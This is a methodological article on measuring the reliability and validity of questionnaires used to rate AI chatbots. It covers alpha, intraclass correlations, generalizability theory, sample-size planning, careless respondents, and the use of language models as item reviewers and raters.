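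| Chatbot | Alpha over three rounds | Questions with all three answers scored 4 or 5 | Questions with all three answers scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.00 | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Copilot | 0.975 | 16 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.859 | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

Gemini had perfect reliability but the fewest good answers. Alpha is high whenever a model does well on the same questions every week and badly on the others, as Gemini did.

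Alpha is also a poor measure of a chatbot's stability, because it depends on how much the chatbot's scores vary between questions. For example, a chatbot might score 5 on every question except for one 4 in each round, each time on a different question. It would be better and steadier than GPT-3.5 was in this study, but its alpha would be about −0.18, because the little variation in its scores is noise. The share of questions on which a chatbot's score changed between rounds would be a clearer measure.

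Binaljadm and colleagues also calculated an ICC with the three chatbots as the columns. It was between 0.34 and 0.39 in each round, which they describe as weak agreement between the chatbots. When one chatbot scored badly on a question, the others were only somewhat likely to score badly on it too. This helps when choosing test questions, but it isn't evidence about the specialists who did the scoring, because they had already merged their scores into one sheet.

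### Agreement about answers and agreement about systems

Agreement can also come mostly from a contrast the researchers built into the study. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) compared a chatbot's answers with clinicians' in counseling for people with diabetes who wear glucose monitors. Clinicians rated the answers on six qualities, and the researchers averaged the six scores. The ICC for absolute agreement was 0.272 for one rater and 0.529 for the average of three.

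The ICC for the average of three raters was lower within each kind of author: 0.354 among the chatbot's answers and 0.125 among the clinicians' answers. Much of the raters' agreement therefore came from the general difference between the two kinds of answer. They agreed much less on which of the chatbot's answers were better than others. Among the six qualities, clinical accuracy had the lowest single-rater ICC, 0.087, and actionability and empathy the highest, 0.324.

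Raters can also agree poorly on single answers while their ratings show fairly clear differences between systems. Ispir, Aslan and Akay (2026), in *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, had three dentists rate 132 answers, 33 from each of four chatbots. The ICC for the three dentists' average rating was 0.349 for overall quality, 0.486 for clinical accuracy, 0.636 for understandability and 0.709 for actionability. The dentists scored the last two with an itemized checklist, which may explain the better agreement. The chatbots still differed significantly on all four measures (p ≤ 0.002).

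An average over 33 answers has much less random error than a single answer's score. The chatbots' averages for overall quality lay between 3.71 and 4.07, with a variance of about 0.025. Variation among answers alone would give such averages a variance of about 0.006, so by a rough calculation their reliability for distinguishing the four chatbots is about 0.77. This estimate accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of dentists. If these three dentists prefer long, detailed answers, their preference favors the same chatbot on all 33 questions, and averaging over questions doesn't remove it. The study also had no formal procedure for hiding which chatbot wrote an answer.

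Ispir and colleagues conclude that the poor agreement rules out a definitive ranking. That conclusion is sensible, but the number of dentists supports it better than the ICC for single answers does.

### Generalizability theory

Each coefficient so far covers only one source of error, either items or raters. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates the error from all sources using the same data. Shrout and Fleiss describe the usual study of raters as its simplest case. A *generalizability study* measures how much each source contributes. A *decision study* then uses these estimates to predict how reliable the scores will be with a given number of raters and items.

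Suppose every rater scores several chatbots on the same items, and the analysis finds these variances:

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 0.10 | Some chatbots are better than others |
| Raters | 0.20 | Some raters are stricter |
| Items | 0.15 | Some items get higher scores for every chatbot |
| Systems × raters | 0.12 | Raters prefer different chatbots |
| Systems × items | 0.08 | Chatbots have different strengths |
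| Raters × items | 0.05 | Raters are strict about different things |
| Remainder | 0.40 | Noise in single answers, such as slips |

To rank chatbots, a researcher needs only the sources that can change their order. Strictness and easy items affect every chatbot equally, so they drop out. Each remaining source of error shrinks with the number of raters, items or both. With five raters and eight items, the error variance is:

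0.12/5 + 0.08/8 + 0.40/(5 × 8) = 0.024 + 0.010 + 0.010 = 0.044

The reliability of the ranking, called the generalizability coefficient, is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.044), or 0.69. It would rise to 0.75 with 16 items instead of eight, and to 0.79 with ten raters instead of five. Doubling the raters helps more than doubling the items in this example because raters' differing preferences are the largest source of error.

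The same data give quite different values of alpha, depending on the rows and columns of the table:

| Calculation | Rows | Columns | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha for one chatbot | Raters | Items | 0.85 |
| Alpha on scores averaged over raters | Systems | Items | 0.86 |
| Alpha on scores averaged over items | Systems | Raters | 0.76 |
| Generalizability coefficient | Systems | Both | 0.69 |

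The alpha of 0.85 describes how well the items separate strict raters from lenient ones. The alpha of 0.86 concerns systems, but it is too high. If these five raters happen to share a preference for a chatbot, its score rises on all eight items and the preference looks like quality. This makes the true part 0.10 + 0.024 instead of 0.10. Alpha over raters is also too high, because all five raters use the same eight items. A chatbot that happens to suit those items gets higher scores from every rater, which makes the true part 0.10 + 0.010. Only the last calculation treats both the raters and the items as samples that another study would replace.

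If a hospital accepts any chatbot that scores above a fixed cutoff, differences in rater strictness and item difficulty also count as error. They add 0.20/5 + 0.15/8 + 0.05/40 = 0.06 to the error variance, which lowers the coefficient to 0.49.

For a study like that of Ispir and colleagues, the analysis would need to include one more source of variation, the differences among a chatbot's answers. It could then separate the dentists' preferences for particular chatbots from their disagreements about single answers. An ICC over 132 answers mixes the two.

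## How many respondents, outputs and AI systems a study needs

A validation study samples respondents, the outputs they rate, the AI systems that produced those outputs, and the raters assigned to each output. A large sample of one does not make up for a small sample of another.

In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, resident physicians rated AI summaries of the phone calls in which doctors arranged to move heart attack patients to another hospital. The study's 496 ratings come from only 31 summaries, each rated on eight attributes by two of seven residents. The two residents gave the same score 62% of the time. Weighted kappa averaged only 0.19, and individual values ranged so widely, from −0.23 to 1, that each probably comes from only a few ratings.

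Adding raters can't fully make up for having too few answers, or the reverse. Suppose raters' preferences for particular chatbots have a variance of 0.12, the quality of a chatbot's answers has a variance of 0.30, and the remaining noise has a variance of 0.40. The error variance of a chatbot's average score is then 0.12/raters + 0.30/answers + 0.40/(raters × answers).

| Raters | Answers per chatbot | Ratings per chatbot | Error variance |
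|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.015 |

With three raters, the error variance can't fall below 0.04, no matter how many answers they read. Ten raters with 30 answers give a much lower error variance for a tenth of the work. If the study has only two chatbots, it can't show whether the questionnaire can rank others, however many raters or answers it includes.

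### Testing whether alpha is high enough

The statistician Douglas Bonett published sample-size formulas for Cronbach's alpha in 2002. Bujang, Omar and Baharum (2018), in *A Review on Sample Size Determination for Cronbach’s Alpha Test*, work through the one for testing whether alpha differs from a chosen minimum:

n = 2k/(k − 1) × (z₁ + z₂)² / (ln δ)² + 2

δ = (1 − minimum alpha) / (1 − expected alpha)

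Here n is the number of respondents and k the number of items. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, and for 90% it is 1.28.

Suppose a developer expects a ten-item scale to have an alpha of 0.80 and wants to show that it is above 0.70. Then δ = 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, whose logarithm is 0.405, and n = 2.22 × 7.85/0.164 + 2, which rounds up to 109. These are some other values for ten items from the table that Bujang and colleagues give:

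| Minimum alpha | Expected alpha | Respondents for 80% power | Respondents for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 23 | 30 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 527 | 705 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 109 | 145 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 17 | 22 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 39 | 51 |

The required sample size depends most on the minimum alpha, the value that the study must show the true alpha exceeds. Researchers commonly set it at zero, and a 15-item scale with an expected alpha of 0.70 then needs only 14 people. But if a study of 14 people finds an alpha of 0.70, the 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.87, which is only enough to conclude that the items are related to some degree. Bujang and colleagues consider a minimum of zero acceptable for pilot studies and recommend 0.50 for showing that consistency is excellent. Even 0.50 is too lenient, because with 23 people and an alpha of 0.80, the interval runs from about 0.62 to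 0.89, so the true value could well be below 0.70.

Short scales need somewhat more people. To tell an alpha of 0.80 from 0.70 with 80% power takes 122 respondents for five items, 146 for three and 193 for two, as in the two-item dimensions of Larasati and colleagues' scale of trust in medical AI. In *A Web-based Sample Size Calculator for Reliability Studies*, Arifin (2018) therefore advises researchers to calculate the number for each subscale and use the largest. He then adds people to allow for dropouts, so a study that needs 86 respondents has to recruit 108 if a fifth are likely to drop out.

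Comparing two alphas takes far more people than testing one. Suppose a developer claims that a 15-item form works better with physicians (alpha 0.80) than with patients (0.70). Testing that claim with 80% power takes 207 people in each group, according to the table in Bujang and colleagues.

### The interval around alpha

A test only settles whether alpha is above a line, and a confidence interval tells the reader more. Oosterwijk points out that agencies that assess psychological tests tend to compare the sample reliability with a cutoff and ignore sampling error. Bonett's approximate 95% interval is easy to calculate:

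ln(1 − alpha) ± 1.96 × √(2k / ((k − 1)(n − 2)))

The calculation uses a logarithm because alpha can't exceed 1, which makes its sampling distribution lopsided. If a pilot of 30 people finds an alpha of 0.80 with ten items, ln(1 − alpha) is ln(0.20) = −1.609, and the margin is 1.96 × 0.282 = 0.552. This puts the logarithm between −2.161 and −1.057, 1 − alpha between 0.115 and 0.347, and alpha between about 0.65 and 0.88.

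Thirty is the number that researchers commonly cite for an alpha of around 0.80. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* advises against adopting it as a fixed figure, and recommends working from the width of interval that the researcher can accept. The formula above, solved for n, does this:

n = 8k/(k − 1) × (1.96 / ln((1 − lower limit)/(1 − upper limit)))² + 2

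With ten items, a 95% confidence interval for alpha from 0.75 to 0.85 requires 8.89 × (1.96/0.511)² + 2, or 133 people. The interval is not symmetric around the sample alpha, which is 0.806 in this case. For an alpha of exactly 0.80 and an interval 0.10 wide, the *correlation measures* code in the R package presize gives 140.

This is how the interval narrows for ten items and a sample alpha of 0.80:

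| Rows in the table | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 to 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.65 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.73 to 0.85 |
| 200 | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

Developers have to guess alpha before they have any data, and at a given sample size, a lower alpha has a wider confidence interval. The manual for statpsych's *size.ci.cronbach*, another R function, recommends planning with the smallest plausible value. For an interval 0.10 wide with ten items, planning for an alpha of 0.70 instead of 0.80 raises the required sample size from about 140 to about 310.

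Even when researchers guess alpha correctly, the confidence interval is wider than they planned about half the time, because the sample alpha is sometimes lower than the true one. Luh (2024), in *A General Framework for Planning the Number of Items/Subjects*, simulated a case of Bonett's with four items, an alpha of 0.70 and a target width of 0.20. Bonett's formula gave 99 people, and the interval was narrow enough in 54% of the simulated studies. Raising this to 80% took 123 people. For ten items, an alpha of 0.80 and a width of 0.10, Luh's method gives 169 people, about 30 more than the simpler formula.

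Luh's calculations assume that the items are interchangeable and that scores follow a normal distribution. Ratings of current chatbots often bunch at 4 and 5, which makes confidence intervals that assume normality less accurate. Bonett and Wright (2015), in *Cronbach's alpha reliability*, offer an interval that doesn't require items to have equal variances or covariances, so a developer can plan with the simple formula and use their interval in the analysis. For omega hierarchical, Kelley and Pornprasertmanit (2016) recommend the bootstrap, which draws respondents at random from the sample thousands of times and recalculates omega hierarchical each time.

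### More items or more people

Luh also offers software for weighing the cost of items against the cost of people. In one example, each item costs $1, each person $4 and each answer 10 cents, and the developer wants an interval 0.15 wide around an alpha of 0.80. The cheapest plan is six items and 90 people, for $420. A two-item form would cost $640 because it needs more people, and a 25-item form would cost $532.

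In this comparison, Luh holds alpha at 0.80 whatever the number of items, which implies that longer forms have noisier items. In practice, a developer who adds items of the same quality gets a higher alpha and a narrower interval. If four items have an alpha of 0.70, 11 items of the same quality have an alpha of about 0.87. Luh's software calculates that an 11-item form needs 101 people for an interval 0.20 wide, assuming an alpha of 0.70. At 0.87, far fewer people would be enough. The software is useful for finding how many people a form of a given length needs, but not for deciding how long the form should be.

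### When the rows are AI systems

The n in these formulas is the number of rows in the data table, so for a system-by-item table it is the number of AI systems. A developer who expects a ten-item scale to separate systems with an alpha of 0.80, and wants to show that the alpha is above 0.70, needs about 109 systems.

Hardly any field of AI has 109 distinct products to rate. A study needs fewer if the scale separates systems very well, because showing that an alpha of 0.90 is above 0.80 takes only 39 systems. The CHARS study, with 36 chatbots, comes close to that. With ten systems, a measured alpha of 0.80 is consistent with a true alpha anywhere from 0.44 to 0.93. The uncertainty is greater still if some of the systems are versions of the same model, because they are not really independent.

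With 385 respondents, the TAIGHA study puts the alpha of the five trust items between about 0.93 and 0.95. Another thousand respondents would narrow that interval slightly, but the study would still cover only one AI adviser.

### Rules of thumb for factor analysis

For factor analysis, developers mostly rely on fixed sample sizes. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* lists several, including minimums of 100 to 250 or 300 people, and a grading in which 100 is poor, 200 fair, 300 good and 1,000 excellent. Another common rule asks for ten respondents per item, which *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* calls the weakest available justification for a sample size.

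In simulations, the required number depends mainly on how strongly the items reflect their factors and how many items each factor has. The strength is often expressed as an item's *communality*, the share of its variance that the factors account for. When an item reflects a single factor, its communality is its squared loading, so a communality of 0.6 means a loading of about 0.77.

| Simulated or recommended case | People needed | Reported in |
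|---|---|---|
| One factor, loadings of 0.50, 3 or 4 items | 190 | *Measurement equivalence of child feeding and eating measures* |
| One factor, loadings of 0.50, 6 or 8 items | 90 | *Measurement equivalence of child feeding and eating measures* |
| Low communalities, about 7 items per factor | 200 | *How do we measure attention?* |
| Moderate communalities, 3 or 4 items per factor | about 200 | *Strengthening Early Nursing Practice* |
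| Communalities of about 0.30, 3 items per factor | 400 to 500 | *Strengthening Early Nursing Practice* |

The first two rows, from simulations by Wolf and colleagues, contradict the rule of ten people per item. That rule would require 30 or 40 people for the short form and 60 or 80 for the longer one, but in the simulations the short form needed about twice as many people as the longer one. With more items per factor, the analysis estimates each loading from more correlations, so errors in single correlations matter less.

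Studies need fewer respondents when loadings are strong, because strong correlations can be estimated more precisely relative to their size. Two items with loadings of 0.5 on the same factor correlate at 0.25, and with 100 respondents the standard error is about 0.09, more than a third of the correlation. With loadings of 0.8, the correlation is 0.64 and the standard error is about 0.06, less than a tenth of the correlation.

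Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of the Large Language Model Privacy Concern Assessment Questionnaire*, explored the structure of six items on how worried people are about privacy when using language models. They used answers from 121 people, which many reviewers would call a small sample. That size was reasonable because all the loadings were at least 0.70 and the analysis pointed to a single dominant factor. But when they tested models on another 240 people, two factors (transparency and control, and data use and risk) fitted significantly better than one. The two factors correlate at 0.83, and a sample of 121 can easily fail to separate factors that are so strongly correlated.

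### Why exploring and confirming need different people

Some of the patterns that an exploratory factor analysis finds are due to chance. If 28 items were completely unrelated, about 19 of their 378 pairs would still correlate above 0.13 or below −0.13 among 212 people. A developer who groups the items that correlate and drops the rest will keep some of these chance correlations. If the confirmatory analysis uses the same answers, these correlations will make the model fit better than it would on new answers. Alpha has the same problem, so developers should compute it from the answers of people whose data they did not use to choose the items.

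In *The Scale for AI Literacy in Health Care Workers*, Ang, Ito and colleagues gave a 28-item questionnaire about skills with AI to 425 employees of one health care organization in Singapore. They split the respondents at random, using the answers of 212 for the exploratory analysis and those of the other 213 for the confirmatory analysis.

They had aimed for at least 10 people per item (280) and preferably 15 (420). The total of 425 met both targets, but they split the sample between two analyses, and the exploratory half had only 7.6 people per item. A developer who plans to split the sample has to apply the ratio to each half.

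Based on the simulation evidence, the small number of items per factor is a more serious weakness. The final scale has 14 items, two for each of seven domains. Reliability ranges from 0.635 to 0.797 for the domain scores, while the total score has an alpha of 0.937. Two-item factors are hard to estimate with a sample of this size. Ang and colleagues also compared four models and chose the best-fitting one, which has a general factor and additional domain factors. If they did this on the confirmatory half, the choice of model was partly exploratory, and a third group would be needed to confirm it.

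Both halves come from the same organization and the same few months, so a random split protects only against chance. If the questionnaire rates AI systems, both halves will also have rated the same systems, and a good fit in the second half doesn't show that the factors hold for other systems. A second sample of new people rating new systems gives much stronger evidence but takes longer to collect.

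### Several ratings from one person

People who rate several chatbots produce more rows, but rows from the same person resemble one another. The *design effect* shows how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. Dividing the total number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings that would estimate an overall average with the same precision.

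In the study of the chatbot usability scale, 209 people filled in 1,292 questionnaires, or about 6.2 each. If ρ, the correlation between ratings by the same person, is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5.2 × 0.3 = 2.6, and the questionnaires are equivalent to about 500 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 360. If each person gave the same rating to every chatbot they rated, ρ would be 1 and the questionnaires would be equivalent to only 209 independent ones.

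The same correlation makes comparisons between chatbots more precise when the same people rate both, because each person's leniency cancels out. If ρ is 0.5 and 100 people each rate two chatbots, the comparison is as precise as one between two separate groups of 200 people, or 400 people in total.

The design effect is only a rough guide for alpha, because alpha depends on variances and covariances, not averages. Putting 1,292 into Bonett's formula when only 209 people answered would make the interval too narrow. A simple remedy is to bootstrap by person, keeping all of each redrawn person's ratings. *Suggestion of confidence interval methods for the Cronbach alpha* gives more formal methods for surveys whose respondents are not a simple random sample.

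### Outputs and raters per output

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* calculated the sample size for the PDSQI-9's reliability study in advance. The calculation assumed at least five raters and scores spread evenly over the five-point scale. Each rater had to complete at least 84 evaluations for 80% power and a precision of 0.1.

Junior physicians took a median of 10.93 minutes per evaluation, including reading the patient's notes, and senior physicians took 9.82. At about 11 minutes each, 84 evaluations take one physician more than 15 hours, so five physicians doing 84 each would need about 77 hours in total. The seven physicians' 779 evaluations would have taken roughly 140 hours, not counting training. This explains why so many other studies use only two raters and a few dozen outputs.

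The calculation can be checked with another formula by Bonett, for the intraclass correlation, which *correlation measures* also contains. The overall reliability of a single PDSQI-9 rater was about 0.57. These are the numbers of summaries needed to estimate it with an interval 0.2 wide, or about 0.1 either way, assuming ten minutes per evaluation:

| Raters per summary | Summaries | Evaluations | Hours of physicians' time |
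|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 177 | 354 | 59 |
| 3 | 110 | 330 | 55 |
| 5 | 78 | 390 | 65 |
| 10 | 61 | 610 | 102 |

With five raters the result is 78, close to the developers' 84. Three raters would have been slightly cheaper, but a panel of three is more likely to share an unusual opinion.

The assumption of evenly spread scores did not hold for comprehensibility. Those scores bunched near the top, so 84 evaluations provide less information about that attribute than the calculation implies. For accuracy, where the reliability of one rater was about 0.43, the formula gives a sample size of 94 summaries.

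These numbers are for estimating how well raters agree about summaries. Showing that one system writes better summaries than another is a separate calculation. Suppose scores averaged over raters have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and a difference of 0.3 points would matter to a hospital. The usual formula for comparing two averages, with 80% power, gives:

n per system = 2 × 7.85 × 0.8² / 0.3² = 112

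With 50 summaries from each system, the smallest difference a study could reliably detect is about 0.45 points.

Some charts are hard for any model, so developers can use fewer patients by giving both systems the same ones. With a correlation of 0.35 between the two systems' scores, about the same as for the chatbots in the implant dentistry study, 73 shared patients would be enough instead of 112 per system.

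### Careless answers and answers from a chatbot

All these numbers refer to usable responses. Yankouskaya and colleagues discarded more than a fifth of their respondents. Zhou and colleagues received 603 responses and had 361 left after preparing the data, a loss of 40%. At that rate, a developer who needs 109 usable responses has to recruit about 180 people.

Careless respondents do more than add noise. Suppose attentive people's answers to ten items each have a variance of 1 and correlate with one another at 0.2, which gives an alpha of 0.71. The next table shows what happens if a tenth of the respondents are careless and pick one of the five points at random for each item.

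| What the careless tenth do | Attentive people's average rating | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because everyone is attentive | any | 0.71 |
| Pick one point and give it to every item | 3.0 | 0.84 |
| Pick a new point for each item | 3.0 | 0.66 |
| Pick a new point for each item | 4.2 | 0.77 |

People who give every item the same answer raise alpha considerably because their answers agree perfectly. Random answers can also raise alpha, as the last row shows. Random answers average about 3, so when attentive users are pleased with a chatbot and average 4.2, careless users score lower on every item, which looks like a consistent difference of opinion. Users rate most current chatbots favorably, so a high alpha can be partly due to inattention.

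Attention checks, such as an item that instructs people to choose "disagree", catch some of these respondents. An item worded in the opposite direction catches those who give the same answer to every item. Developers should set the rules for excluding people before they see the data, and report alpha with and without the excluded answers. Otherwise they can keep adjusting the rules until the figures look good.

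Respondents who let a chatbot fill in the form are harder to detect. A language model can pass an attention check and will notice a reverse-worded item. Its answers are likely to be consistent, so they tend to raise alpha even though nobody has used the system being rated. Recruiting more respondents does not help, since the proportion of chatbot answers stays the same.

The best protection against ratings from people who haven't used the system is to tie each completed questionnaire to a record of use. Researchers can have participants talk to the chatbot on the study's own website, check that a conversation took place, and ask about something specific that happened in it. They can also run supervised sessions with fewer people. A hundred respondents who certainly used the system provide better evidence than a thousand who may not have, as long as a hundred are enough to give a confidence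 interval as narrow as the developers need.

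## When AI models review the items or fill in the questionnaire

Physicians take about ten minutes to rate one AI-written summary with PDSQI-9. A language model can fill in the same form in seconds, and it can also review a draft questionnaire's items in place of an expert panel. If a model approves a bad item, testing with real users may still reveal the problem. But when a model fills in the form, its scores are the data, and nobody will notice its mistakes unless people rate some of the same outputs.

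### Automatic review of items

Researchers often skip content validation because it takes money and specialized knowledge. *AI-Augmented Content Validation in Behavioral Research* (Pillet, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents RATER, a free website that checks whether a questionnaire's items match their construct, are distinct from other constructs, and together cover the whole construct.

The first two checks resemble what Colquitt and colleagues call definitional correspondence and definitional distinctiveness. They measured both by having 6,240 online participants judge the items of 112 published scales. Suppose people rate from 1 to 7 how well the item "The chatbot's answers are dependable" fits a definition of trust and how well it fits a definition of reliability. If the averages are 6.0 and 5.8, the item corresponds well to trust but hardly distinguishes it from reliability.

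RATER replaces these participants with two AI models, RATERC and RATERD (the last letters presumably stand for correspondence and distinctiveness). The models draw on scales from 2,443 journal articles in eight disciplines. They use BERT, a language model that represents the meaning of a text as numbers, and GPT, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT. Pillet and colleagues ran six studies, which they say confirm that the system is accurate, reliable and useful. They present it as an addition to the usual validation process.

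The coverage check would be the most valuable of the three, because experts' ratings of single items cannot reveal a gap. But a model can find a missing topic only if the definition or the model's training material points to it. Published scales are a poor guide to what a questionnaire about chatbots should include, because questionnaires about coworkers or shops never needed an item on invented references. RATER is probably better at detecting items that don't fit their definition than at detecting what the definition omits.

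In *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment*, Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco (2025) directly compared models with people. Ten psychology graduate students rated items from two personality questionnaires, and the researchers calculated Lawshe's content validity ratio from the ratings. They then used language models to convert each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and used the embeddings to predict which trait each item measures.

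The students did better on the questionnaire that describes behavior, and the models did better on the one with short descriptions such as "talkative". This is probably because "talkative" is close in meaning to "extraversion", while linking a described action to a trait takes some knowledge of people. Items about AI systems mostly describe behavior, such as "It tells me when it does not know", so this result favors human reviewers. But the models were small and of an older type, so a current chatbot might do better.

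*Are LLMs better expert judges?* tested eleven newer models by having them repeatedly rate items for relevance, including control items unrelated to the construct. Several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, gave nearly the same ratings every time and identified the irrelevant items more accurately than panels of psychology students and academics.

This test was easy because the control items were far from the construct in meaning. Weak items in a real draft are usually close to the construct but don't quite fit it, like the value-alignment item about influence over the system's decisions, which passed a panel of seven human experts. The study recommends using models' ratings to complement those of human experts.

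*Synthetic Content Validation of Pediatric Trust Instruments Using Persona-Driven Large Language Models* compared a human panel with a panel of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4) instructed to answer as particular kinds of expert. Both panels reviewed the same questionnaires about trust between physicians and the families of sick children, and they agreed on the relevance of 89% to 100% of the items. This agreement shows little, because both panels' ratings put every part of the questionnaires above the S-CVI threshold of 0.80, and two panels that approve of most items will often agree whatever they know about the subject. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was as low as 0.20 within one panel.

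The same researchers also asked chatbots to calculate how similar the items' wording was, but the results were so unreliable that they used an ordinary program instead. Developers who want a content validity index should likewise collect the models' ratings and calculate the index themselves.

### How many experts a panel of models is worth

Ten approvals from one model asked the same question ten times show that its output is stable, but they are still one opinion. If ten independent experts all approve an item, the lower bound on the approval rate among all such experts is 0.69, compared with 0.025 if a single expert is asked and approves.

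Asking ten different models should help, provided they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how different the mistakes are, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In two of the tasks, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose between two hypotheses. Each task had 1,000 items, and 100 people had labeled every item. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it departed from the majority of those people, and calculated:

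effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The number of independent votes that a panel of models is worth is k/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between two models' errors. The denominator is the design effect. On the first task r was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes.

| Task | Effective votes, nine models | Effective votes, human annotators | Majority of the nine models correct | Best single model correct |
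|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.2 | 5.8 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.4 | 4.8 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choice of hypothesis | 2.5 | 4.0 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Adding more models like these would hardly help. With r at 0.391, the number of effective votes can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On the first task, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong about 9% of the time.

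Human annotators also shared errors, but less often. The comparison may slightly favor people, because the correct answer was the one most people chose. Labeling sentence pairs also differs from judging whether an item belongs on a questionnaire, so the figure of two votes may not apply exactly. If it is roughly right, unanimous approval from nine models is weak evidence that an item belongs, since two reviewers deciding by coin toss would both approve it one time in four.

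Using a different type of AI judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and decision models, another kind of automatic judge, tend to make the same errors when scoring against rubrics. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was shared training material, overly literal reading, conventions missing from the rubric, or disagreement among the human raters who set the standard.

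Developers can therefore use a panel of models for the first screening, to remove items that are plainly off the subject. The panel can also suggest missing topics, since a suggestion is useful wherever it comes from. But it can't supply the number of experts that a content validity figure assumes. Developers should report the models' ratings separately from the experts' and count repeated runs of one model as a single reviewer. Song and colleagues did at least count ChatGPT as only one of the five reviewers of FALCON-AI.

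### MAAC, a questionnaire that one model fills in

*Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026) validated a questionnaire that a language model fills in. MAAC (Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition) has 54 items on how an AI system goes about a task, six for each of nine dimensions. DeepSeek-Chat V3 was the only rater. For each dimension, it read a scenario and an AI system's response, scored the six items from 1 to 5, and added evidence, reasoning and a confidence score. The dimension score is the average of the six item scores.

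The researchers drew the scenarios from a pool of more than 4,000 decision problems at three levels of difficulty. They tested eight versions of the form, numbered 4.0 to 4.7, on 1,774 to 2,196 responses each. The first seven versions date from four days in March 2026. After each round they ran a confirmatory factor analysis, rewrote the items that loaded below 0.40, and tested the new version on new responses. The next table compares the first round, where the alphas come from 594 responses, with version 4.5, which had 2,193 responses.

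| Dimension | Alpha, version 4.0 | Alpha, version 4.5 | CFI, version 4.5 | RMSEA, version 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Load | −0.152 | 0.765 | 0.878 | 0.153 |
| Tool Execution | 0.107 | 0.794 | 0.929 | 0.121 |
| Content Quality | 0.526 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.228 |
| Memory Integration | 0.610 | 0.841 | 0.912 | 0.162 |
| Complexity Handling | 0.538 | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.106 |
| Hallucination Control | 0.527 | 0.881 | 0.971 | 0.125 |
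| Knowledge Transfer | 0.945 | 0.924 | 0.955 | 0.162 |
| Processing Efficiency | 0.621 | 0.848 | 0.932 | 0.141 |
| Process-Outcome Alignment | 0.722 | 0.784 | 0.934 | 0.134 |

In the final version, alpha ranged from 0.770 to 0.922, and 53 of the 54 items had loadings of at least 0.40. Cognitive Load initially had a negative alpha, which happens when the average covariance between items is negative, meaning that they tend to move in opposite directions.

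In a trial batch of 599 responses, DeepSeek's output sometimes lacked items or contained extra ones. Alpha was 0.008 for Complexity Handling and 0.026 for Hallucination Control, and Doleh and colleagues blame the malformed output. But the paper lists the same nine alphas, to three decimal places, for a later batch of 300 responses with no malformed output. One of the two tables must be wrong, and if the figures belong to the later batch, malformed output can't explain them.

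The alphas for versions 4.1 and 4.3 are also identical for eight of the nine dimensions, although the researchers changed 32 items between the two versions. This looks like a copying error, and it makes the paper's account of steady improvement harder to trust.

### A scale that was consistent and wrong

The Tool Execution scale measures how well an AI system uses tools. In one condition of the study, the system had no tools, and DeepSeek marked its responses down for not using any. The scale's alpha was still 0.758, above the usual minimum. If the trial batch mixed responses with and without tools, this error probably raised alpha, because it lowered the scores on several items for the same responses.

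Doleh and colleagues rewrote the scale so that it no longer penalized responses for lacking tools the system did not have. The average score rose from 3.02 to 4.78. With scores bunched near 5, the items had little variation to share. Alpha fell to 0.107, so a developer who relied on alpha alone would have kept the faulty version.

Later rewrites brought alpha back to about 0.79. But the large validation rounds used the baseline condition, in which the responding system has no tools, and the researchers haven't yet made the planned comparison with systems that have them. The study therefore can't show that Tool Execution separates good use of tools from bad.

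### Revising until the figures pass

The rounds up to version 4.6 involved 58 changes to items, which is more than the number of items on the form. Doleh and colleagues tested each version on new responses, which protects against choosing items that fit one sample by chance. With about 2,200 responses, the 95% interval around an alpha of 0.70 runs from about 0.68 to 0.72, so the final scales did not pass the threshold by chance. DeepSeek's scores on the six items of each dimension now vary together, and would probably do so again on similar scenarios.

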